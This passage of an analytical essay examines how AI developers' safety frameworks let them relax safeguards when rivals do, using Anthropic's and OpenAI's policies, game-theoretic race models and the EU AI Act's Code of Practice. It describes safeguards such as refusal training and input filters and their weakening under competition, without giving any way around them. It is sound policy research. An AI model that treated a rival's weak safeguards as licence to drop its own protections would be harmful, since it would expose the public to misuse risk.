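# Uniform legal duties as a remedy when AI developers relax safety thresholds because rivals do

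## How companies' safety thresholds came to depend on their rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework for advanced AI in September 2023 under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for, what protections it will add when it finds them, and who in the company decides. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI. The frameworks are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have also included competitor clauses, which make some of their own requirements depend on what other developers do.

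### A threshold and its safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the developer must add protection or stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic's assessors imagine a would-be attacker with money, up to a year to spend and no special expertise. They compare what that person could achieve with full use of the model and with the online resources of 2023. A model might cross the threshold if it could talk a novice through the laboratory failures that usually end such projects, but not if it only repeated a textbook.

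A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk it poses. For this weapons threshold, Anthropic requires a package called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). To limit misuse, the company must train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that screen questions and answers, vet the few users who get exemptions, and pay outsiders to look for ways around these measures. It must also protect the model's trained parameters, because a thief who copies them can remove the refusals. The security measures are meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not a state that specifically targets Anthropic. Anthropic expected roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on them.

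Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 without being sure that it had to. In a post explaining a later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that thresholds set in advance had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. A developer that has this much trouble telling whether its own model has crossed a threshold will presumably have more trouble with a competitor's, which matters for any clause that depends on what a competitor has built.

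Anthropic measures this threshold against a 2023 baseline, and OpenAI measures its own biological threshold against the tools of 2021. Because these baselines are fixed, a rival's dangerous release does not move the threshold. It can change the safeguards that the company requires of itself once a model crosses the threshold, and the competitor clauses apply to those safeguards.

### OpenAI's section 4.3

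OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical when it opens a route to such harm that has no ready precedent. OpenAI will not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development too.

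Section 4.3 deals with a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Its heading is "Marginal risk", the term for the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already pose. OpenAI reasons that the rival's action could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on these conditions:

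- it has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this;
- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to validate that claim.

OpenAI gives the avoidance of "a race to the bottom on safety" as its purpose in the last of these.

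The conditions rule out a silent relaxation, or one based on a rumour about a competitor's plans. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, and they let it relax further the weaker its competitor's safeguards are. If a competitor releases a model with no protection at all, almost any safeguard is more protective than the competitor's, and almost any relaxation adds little to the existing risk.

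OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less conspicuous way. Before a release, its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the planned safeguards suffice. Under section 4.2, the group weighs, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployments and any public evidence of the safeguards on them. The conditions in section 4.3 do not apply to this assessment, so the group could presumably accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of what is already available elsewhere, without anyone calling this an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which would give outsiders some chance of noticing.

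### Anthropic's clause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's clause is older and has changed more. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In one of the policy's two mentions of rivals, a footnote on measuring risk, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, on the grounds that a catastrophic risk from another company's model would not make the same risk acceptable from its own.

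The other place was an exception in the main text, among the procedures for amending the policy. It covered an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help in the defence. A commercial competitor that only skimped on its filters would have fallen far short of this standard. In such an emergency, Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions, but only in consultation with government authorities, and it would make the case in public as far as possible.

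Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, had a much wider exception, in a footnote to a sentence about who approves changes to the policy. It applied if any other actor at the frontier passed a capability threshold, or was on track to pass one imminently, without equivalent safeguards, and that actor's actions posed a serious risk for the world. The exception no longer required bad intent, an imminent catastrophe, a defensive use for AI, or consultation with government. The new justification was that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", which is close to the reasoning that the 2023 footnote had ruled out. If Anthropic did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own part in it, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

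The wording was unchanged in version 2.2 of May 2025, whose opening summary still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Williams and Freund point out that the footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Many readers still took the promise to pause as binding, and some lost trust in the company when it dropped that promise in 2026.

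That happened in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. By then, several governments had begun to require published frameworks. Anthropic now separates the measures it expects to carry out regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Williams and Freund say the baseline has changed from a high level of protection, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match it, to a lower level, which it raises if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

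This is less of a retreat for the biological example than it may sound. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July, has a threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons that closely resembles the old one. Anthropic commits there to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what its rivals do, and the footnote that would have let it lower them is gone. The newer policy is therefore firmer than the old one on this one threshold, at least until the company amends it.

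Anthropic's commitments begin to depend on its rivals at the next threshold up, which covers novel weapons. A model crosses that threshold when a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It recommends a considerably stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably. That would probably require security at about the level that the research institute RAND calls SL4, which is meant to keep states from stealing a model. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the stricter standard alone.

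Appendix A of the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in response to competitors. Two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, and the bar for that label is very high. Under version 3.4, either Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress would have to double, plausibly because of the automation of AI research.

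If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes its lead is significant. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying if needed. In the remaining scenario, which applies at any level of capability, a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

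These scenarios do not cover a close race in which at least one contender lacks strong safety measures. Appendix A does not require Anthropic to delay anything in that case, and a single careless competitor is enough to create it, because the duty to match competitors depends on evidence about all of them. Anthropic's remaining duties are mostly procedural. If it finds that the risk from the industry as a whole is high, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little, it must explain how its models and protections compare with those of competitors, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve.

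Anthropic is not obliged to pause, but it may still do so voluntarily. A revision in April 2026 made explicit that the company remains free to pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But a company can end a voluntary pause when it likes, and pressure from a rival is one obvious reason it might.

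### Two reasons to relax

Companies tend to make two arguments for these clauses without separating them. The first is that safeguards take staff and time, and a pause takes a great deal of time, so a careful developer loses ground to a careless one. Anthropic argues that this commercial loss would also reduce safety, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The same pressure can distort how companies measure risk. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had an incentive under its old policy not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause.

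The cost in practice depends on the level of safeguard. Anthropic reports that it put ASL-3 in place alone and at reasonable cost, which suggests that the argument from cost has been fairly weak so far at the lower biological threshold. It worries about higher levels, where it thinks some protections may be impossible without collective action. It cites RAND's judgement that the strictest security standard, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In both its February and July 2026 texts, Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had not yet arisen.

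The other argument is about marginal risk, and it would hold even if safeguards cost nothing. To use invented figures, suppose that an unprotected model of a certain ability would raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. If only one company has such a model, perfect safeguards on it would prevent that increase. If a rival has already released an equally able model with no safeguards, the chance is 3 in 1,000 anyway, and the first company's safeguards reduce it by almost nothing because an attacker would use the rival's model. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards. That is true of each system on its own, but the danger to the public depends on the least protected system that is able enough.

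The figures make the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. The rival's model may be weaker or harder to obtain, in which case the first company's safeguards keep part of their value. The argument is also much stronger for misuse than for harm a model does on its own initiative, for which OpenAI plans separate safeguards. An attacker turned away by one model can go to another, but a rival's carelessness with its own system doesn't make OpenAI's system less dangerous to run. Someone also has to estimate the marginal risk, and Williams and Freund observe that a company allowed to proceed only if its own contribution is small has an incentive to find that it is small.

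The arguments from competitive pressure and marginal risk can apply separately. A competitor with excellent safeguards and a faster product gives a company a commercial reason to relax its thresholds, but doing so would still add risk. An unprotected model from a university that sells nothing puts no commercial pressure on the company, but it does reduce the risk that relaxing would add. OpenAI's section 4.3 and Anthropic's 2024 footnote rely on marginal risk, while the 2026 rewrite uses both arguments.

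Every clause described so far is a company's promise about its own conduct rather than a law, and the company can change it by publishing a new version. Would a law that bound all developers to the same safeguards remove either of the reasons for relaxing them, cost and marginal risk?

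## How a common rule changes the incentive to relax

A law that held every developer to the same safeguards could in principle remove both reasons to relax them. No company would lose customers to a less careful rival, and attackers would have no unprotected model to turn to. But a law may cover only some developers or let each choose its own safeguards, and either can undo much of the effect.

The idea owes much to a case the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1973. Many ice hockey players thought it foolish to play without a helmet, but most did so because a player who wore one alone expected to be at a slight disadvantage. The same players might vote for a rule requiring everyone to wear a helmet. Under that rule, nobody would give up an advantage, and everyone would be less likely to suffer a head injury.

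Hockey helmets are an imperfect comparison for AI safeguards because a helmet protects the player who wears it, while the safeguards on an AI model mostly protect other people. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) expect AI companies to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders. AI companies therefore have a weaker reason than hockey players to support a common rule, unless carelessness across the industry would hurt them too.

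### The level playing field

AI executives have described themselves much as Schelling described the players. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said that he would prefer that as well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange, along with Amodei's caveat that an enforceable agreement to slow down is very hard to get. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and one of its executives explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to the news site Semafor.

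A law could provide the enforcement that such an agreement lacks. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, a California bill on advanced AI that became law in 2025, it warned that without the bill, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that the bill codified companies' voluntary commitments "to establish a level playing field".

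Anthropic used the same phrase, but the bill it described would set a common standard only for disclosure. Every large developer would have to publish a safety framework and report on its models, and would face penalties for breaking its own commitments. Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the prescriptive technical mandates of an earlier bill. The bill would make weak safeguards harder to hide, but Anthropic did not claim that it would make developers strengthen them.

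In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic goes further, writing that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, meaning those whose models are at or near the highest current capability. The third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Anthropic also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

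In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that he supported transparency laws while the form of the danger was unclear, but now wants binding rules, including compulsory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block their release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. He also proposed common safety standards for companies in democratic countries. Some of these standards would need government support because of legal obstacles to coordination.

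Like Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published blueprints for federal legislation, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). But a company can support a common rule without saying how strict it should be. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal covered preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, in far more detail than thresholds.

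Companies also have commercial reasons to want a common rule. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed everyone could help the leader keep its lead. The argument for a rule can still be right if its supporters benefit, as hockey players who voted for helmets would, but the leader's commercial interest is a good reason not to let it decide what the rule requires.

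### Two developers and a fine

In a small game that illustrates the incentives, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep or relax their safeguards. The figures are invented and show each developer's profit in millions of dollars.

| | B keeps | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | A 100, B 100 | A 70, B 120 |
| **A relaxes** | A 120, B 70 | A 85, B 85 |

If only one of two rival developers relaxes its safety threshold, it saves money and wins customers from the other. If both relax, neither wins customers from the other, and both lose something to accidents, lawsuits and public distrust.

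If A expects B to keep its safeguards, A earns 120 by relaxing its own and 100 by keeping them, a difference of 20. If A expects B to relax, A earns 85 by relaxing and 70 by keeping its safeguards, a difference of 15. A earns more by relaxing in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore relax and earn 85 each, although they would have earned 100 each if both had kept their safeguards.

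The last comparison is why both companies might support a law. The argument depends heavily on companies losing money when everybody is careless. If both earned 105 after relaxing together, neither would have a financial reason to want a law, however much the public wanted one.

Trust alone would not help here. Askell and colleagues analyse a general game of this kind, in which a company cooperates if it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. If p is the probability A assigns to B keeping its safeguards, then with the figures above A expects 70 + 30p from keeping its own and 85 + 35p from relaxing them. Relaxing is therefore better for A by 15 + 5p, and this advantage grows as A becomes more confident that B will keep its safeguards.

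A penalty can remove the incentive to relax if the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that a developer who relaxes has to pay it, is large enough. If it exceeds 20, A does better by keeping its safeguards whatever B does, and both developers end up with 100. If it is between 15 and 20, a developer gains by relaxing only if the other keeps its safeguards. At 17, for example, relaxing yields 103 rather than 100 if the other developer keeps its safeguards, but 68 rather than 70 if the other has already relaxed. One developer is then likely to relax while the other does not, which a level playing field should prevent.

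A fine of 1 million dollars, roughly California's maximum for a single violation, would be far too small in this game even if detection were certain. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover, the scale that the EU uses for these models, would be 600 million dollars for a company with a turnover of 20 billion. That would outweigh the 20 million dollar gain from relaxing if the chance of detection and punishment exceeded about 3.3 per cent (20 divided by 600).

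This makes the larger fine seem more than enough to deter relaxing, but that depends on the gain being only 20 million. If relaxing let the company release a leading model several months earlier and earn an extra billion dollars, a fine of 600 million would not deter it, even if the company were certain to be fined. The gain is probably largest near the frontier, where the danger is also greatest.

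### Removing the incentive or outweighing it

A fine adds a cost to relaxing the threshold but leaves the 20 million gain in place. The company still profits from any relaxation that escapes the fine, such as a generous reading of an ambiguous test, and from an exemption, a delay or a weaker law. Regulators therefore have to keep detecting violations, and the fines have to grow with the gain.

A law can remove the incentive to relax when a company wants to do so only because it expects its rival to. Hassabis and Amodei described this motive in January. Suppose A values relaxing alone at 95 rather than 120, because it takes the danger to its own future seriously, and the other figures stay the same. A now prefers to keep its safeguards if B does (100 against 95), but still prefers to relax if B relaxes (85 against 70). It will keep them if it thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to do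 the same. A law that made B's compliance that likely would remove A's reason to relax, and the regulator might seldom have to fine anyone.

Executives' statements do not reliably show whether real companies are in this position. A company that secretly wants to be the only one relaxing its safety thresholds has good reason to claim that it would slow down if others did. Legislators who believe the claim may set a penalty that is too low.

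A law can also make it much harder to relax safety thresholds. Askell and colleagues note that regulation either removes the option to underinvest in safety or penalizes it with sanctions and fines. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block a release, which would remove the option for any model that needs government clearance. A company would still gain from a lenient examiner, so the pressure to relax would shift from the company's own decision to the examination.

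Older industries offer some encouragement. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues ask why they do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have together made selling unsafe products expensive. They think these pressures are weaker in AI, partly because neither customers nor regulators can easily judge how safe a system is.

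### A third developer outside the law

A third developer, C, that has weak safeguards and is not covered by the law would take customers from both A and B. A and B would then earn 80 each instead of 100 if they kept their safeguards. If one of them relaxed alone, it could win some of those customers back and earn 105. The gain from relaxing would be 25 rather than 20, so an expected penalty of 22 would no longer be enough to deter it.

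A penalty above 25 million would still keep A and B from relaxing their safeguards alone. But no penalty on A and B would restore the 20 million that each has lost by keeping its safeguards while C does not. That loss gives both of them a reason to ask legislators to weaken the law, and they can now make that case together instead of trying to outdo each other.

They could also appeal to the public interest by arguing from marginal risk. If C's model is as capable as theirs and easy to obtain, the law makes A and B pay for misuse protections that C's model has largely made useless. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* applies similar reasoning to a pause. If the United States paused and China did not, the risk from AI that escapes human control might not fall, because Chinese models would pose that risk instead as they caught up with American ones and eventually overtook them.

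Developers can also escape a national law by relocating. Askell and colleagues observe that AI companies can generally move easily, and that national regulation could therefore lead countries to compete for them instead of making development more responsible. A law that applies to developers based on where they sell, rather than where their offices are, would be less vulnerable to relocation.

C matters only if customers or attackers could use its model in place of A's. A small company with a much weaker model takes few customers from A and gives an attacker little that A's safeguards would have withheld. A law can leave such companies out with little harm, although it may need to cover them later as their models improve. Later sections examine which developers existing laws do not cover.

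### Thresholds that developers can rewrite

So far the law has fixed what counts as relaxing. Suppose instead that it requires each developer to publish and follow its own thresholds and safeguards, but lets the developer change them. A can then publish a weaker version first and relax afterwards. This breaks no rule, so A faces no penalty, whether the fine is 1 million or 600 million. A and B are back in the original game, where a developer gains 20 by relaxing if the other keeps its safeguards and 15 if the other does not.

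Such a law can still do some good. It punishes a developer that relaxes in secret or before changing its document, and a developer that makes the change publicly may lose some customers, staff or political goodwill. If that loss were worth more than 20 million, disclosure alone would be enough to deter relaxing. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even though it lost some people's trust by doing so.

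A law that requires developers to publish safety documents without setting a required level of safety could also make it easier for some of them to use their competitor clauses to relax. OpenAI, for example, can invoke its clause only after confirming a rival's lapse, and the rival's own published documents would be useful evidence.

For a common rule to keep a developer from relaxing because of its rivals, four conditions have to hold:

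- the rule fixes a level of protection that developers cannot lower for themselves;
- it covers every rival that could take a significant number of customers or supply attackers with a comparable model;
- regulators enforce it, which requires them to detect violations and act on them;
- the expected penalty exceeds what a developer gains by relaxing.

Legislators can use a larger fine to compensate for imperfect detection and, to some extent, for a rival outside the law, but a larger fine also increases pressure to amend the law. No fine can compensate for the lack of a fixed level, because there is no violation to punish. Meeting the four conditions also doesn't ensure that the level is high enough, since a rule that fixed very weak safeguards for everyone could satisfy them all.

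### What formal models of AI races find

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises an early model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which represents its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.

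The model has no regulator, but a legal minimum is easy to add. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and its only rival's is 0.6, both know this, and each wants only to win without a disaster. With no law, the rival can drop all its precautions and score 0.6. The leader can then win only if it keeps its safety below 0.2, the size of its lead. This fits the original finding, as Askell and colleagues report it, that a frontrunner takes more risks when a competitor is close.

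Suppose a law sets a minimum safety of 0.3. If it binds both teams, the rival can score no more than 0.3, and the leader can win with a safety of just under 0.5. If it binds only the leader, the leader can score no more than 0.5, and the rival wins with a safety of just under 0.1.

| Legal minimum | Winner | Winner's safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | just under 0.2 |
| 0.3 for both teams | Leader | just under 0.5 |
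| 0.3 for the leader only | Rival | just under 0.1 |

With these figures, a law that misses the runner-up is worse than no law, though this is not always true. If a minimum of 0.5 binds only the leader, the rival has enough room to win with a safety level of just under 0.3, which is well below the leader's required minimum but better than the 0.2 reached without a law. In both cases, the team that the law does not cover wins the race.

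*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a more sceptical conclusion about regulation. In its model, developers compete for a final prize that takes a number of steps to reach. A careful developer pays a cost at each step. A careless one avoids that cost and works s times as fast, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. An inspector may also catch it at any step, and it then earns nothing for that step. Over time, developers copy whichever behaviour earns more.

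Careless developers move s times as fast as careful ones but keep their earnings only with probability 1 − p. When the race is short and the prize very large, developers as a group therefore do better by being careful if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But careful behaviour spreads only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), a much higher threshold. The 3 is the ratio of what careless and careful developers win against the two types of rival. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful one and half of it against another careless one, for a total of 1.5, while a careful developer wins half against another careful one and nothing against a careless one, for a total of 0.5.

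For a careless developer that works 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are about 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers are careful anyway and regulation has no effect. Between the limits, they are careless although they would all earn more by being careful, so regulation helps. Below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues find that carelessness is better for the group and that regulation would reduce welfare.

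That last result should carry little weight where the danger is a mass-casualty attack. The model measures welfare as the average benefit to the developers in the race. Han and colleagues also let a setback hurt other participants and found similar results, but the average excludes people outside the race. If their losses counted, careful development would be worthwhile at a much lower probability of disaster than 33 per cent, and regulation would help across a wider range.

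In one of their simulations, p was 60 per cent and the inspector caught careless developers at half of all steps, yet carelessness still took over. A caught developer lost the benefit of one step, worth 4, while the final prize was worth 10,000. Frequent inspections achieve little if the penalty is tiny compared with the prize, as it is with the fine of 1 million above.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two firms would slow down without any law. Each firm can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing course alone, and the firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown to the pace of safety research.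 At intermediate risk, racing and holding back are both equilibria. At high risk, only holding back is an equilibrium.

A law is most promising when the risk is intermediate. Each firm would then hold back if it expected the other to, so a rule that changed their expectations might need only modest penalties. At low risk, a firm gains by relaxing even if the other holds back, so the penalty has to outweigh that gain. The relevant risk is to the firms' own profits, which may be small even when the danger to the public is large. Fudenberg and Koh note that holding back would be easier to sustain if firms took losses to society into account.

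They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can keep a new model hidden from its rival for some time can build a larger lead before the rival responds, so it has more reason to abandon restraint. A regulator that sees only released models would have a similar problem. This supports the case for disclosure even where a law sets no safety level, provided the disclosure covers internal models.

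*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) casts doubt on the assumption that a greater danger restrains competitors. In its model, the winner of the race gains a sizeable advantage, and the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable, so players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Much therefore depends on whether AI companies are competing for continuing profits, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, or for a single decisive lead. If they are competing for a decisive lead, fear of disaster will do little to restrain them, and fines may not do much either.

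*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two 2026 papers, comes closest to addressing a rival outside the law. In its model, each firm decides when to stop development permanently, without knowing whether its rival is rational or one that never stops. If a firm has little trust that its rival is rational, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

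To a company covered by the law, a developer beyond its reach may look much like a rival that never stops, even though that developer is not irrational. If so, a law that binds A and B can build trust between them but not their trust in C. The comparison is limited because the model has only two firms and no fines. Risk in the model also depends only on the more advanced firm, so C would not add to it while it remained behind. C could still take customers from A and B, and its AI system might already be capable enough for an attacker.

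## What the EU AI Act fixes and what it leaves to each developer

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine those that do not. But the Act sets no maximum level of risk for a model. Each developer proposes its own limit, and the Commission can challenge it afterwards. How firmly the Act holds a developer to its limit therefore depends on what the Commission will accept.

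### From classification to Article 55

The strictest duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A provider is roughly the company that develops a model and offers it in the EU, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models.

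Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 52, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition, or once it knows that the model will. A provider can dispute the presumption, but it must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

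Once a model is in the class, its provider's central duty is to evaluate it and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks (*Article 55*, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website). The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Article 55 does not list capability thresholds or specify the safeguards a model needs at each one.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

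### Acceptable risk under the Code of Practice

A provider can show that it meets Article 55 by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission published the code in July 2025 and has since confirmed, together with a board of member states, that it is adequate for this purpose. Only one of its three chapters deals with systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters call it "a way of complying", which suggests that providers could comply in other ways.

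A company that signs must write a safety framework much like those that Anthropic and OpenAI already had. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, Measure 4.1 requires the company to define capability thresholds, called "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. The company must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and justify its claim that the tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, because its tests may underestimate the model's capabilities and users may find ways around its safeguards.

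Each company decides where to set its tiers. One company could set its first biological tier at a model that helps a science undergraduate make a weapon, and another at a model that can replace a world-leading specialist. Both tiers could be measurable and above what the companies' current models can do. The second company would have to justify treating everything below its tier as acceptable, which might be difficult, but no measure in the Code forbids setting the tier that high.

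Measure 4.2 allows the company to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, withhold or recall the model where necessary, and repeat the assessment. The measure makes no exception for competitive pressure. Anthropic's own policy does not require it to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, but by signing the Code, Anthropic agreed to hold back any model whose risk it finds unacceptable.

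Measure 1.3 requires the company to keep its framework up to date and log how and why it made each change. The company must review the framework at least once a year after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. It must give an unredacted copy of any new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it. The company doesn't need the Office's approval, so a weaker version can take effect before anyone outside the company has read it.

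The framework must also be "at least state-of-the-art", a standard that depends partly on what other companies do. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risk. If one company dropped an effective filter, the filter would remain best practice because the others would still consider it the best method. If they all came to accept a cheaper filter as good enough, best practice could weaken, even though research would still show that the old filter worked better.

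Individual safeguards must be "appropriate", and under the Code's definition, best practice is sometimes enough. A recital adds that companies will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. These rules make it difficult to justify outdated tests and filters. They do much less to limit the remaining risk, since a company can measure a danger with the best available methods and still set a risk tier that tolerates a great deal of it.

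### Relaxing a tier because a rival has

Suppose company A has signed the Code, and its framework has a tier for models that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. At that tier, the framework requires filters that outside testers have failed to break after several weeks of trying. Company B then releases a comparable model with filters that testers break in an afternoon. A wants to release its own model at once, with filters it has barely tested.

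A would have to rewrite its framework, record what changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office. It would also have to submit a report on the model, with a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable. The report is normally due by the day of release, but the Office can allow up to 15 more business days if A is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. If A wanted to loosen the filters on a model already on the market, it would have to finish a full new assessment first.

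Losing customers to B would not be a valid reason. The criteria in Measure 4.1 concern risk, and nothing in the measure lets a company weigh its commercial position against that risk. So the Code, as written, does not let a company relax its tiers to avoid the delay and lost market share that safeguards cause. But A could hide that motive fairly easily by writing that new evidence had shown its old tier to be too cautious. The claim might be hard to refute, given how ambiguous Anthropic found its own biological tests.

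A could instead argue from marginal risk. OpenAI, which has signed the Code, reserves the right to do so in section 4.3 of its framework. Measure 4.1 does not obviously exclude this argument, because it concerns risk rather than lost customers. The argument succeeds only if a company is allowed to consider its rivals' models when it assesses its own, and several references to other models in the Act and the Code bear on that question.

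### References to other models

The EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties cover models with high-impact capabilities, which the European Commission's *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The comparison is with the most advanced models at the time, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, so a model can fall behind the frontier without becoming any safer.

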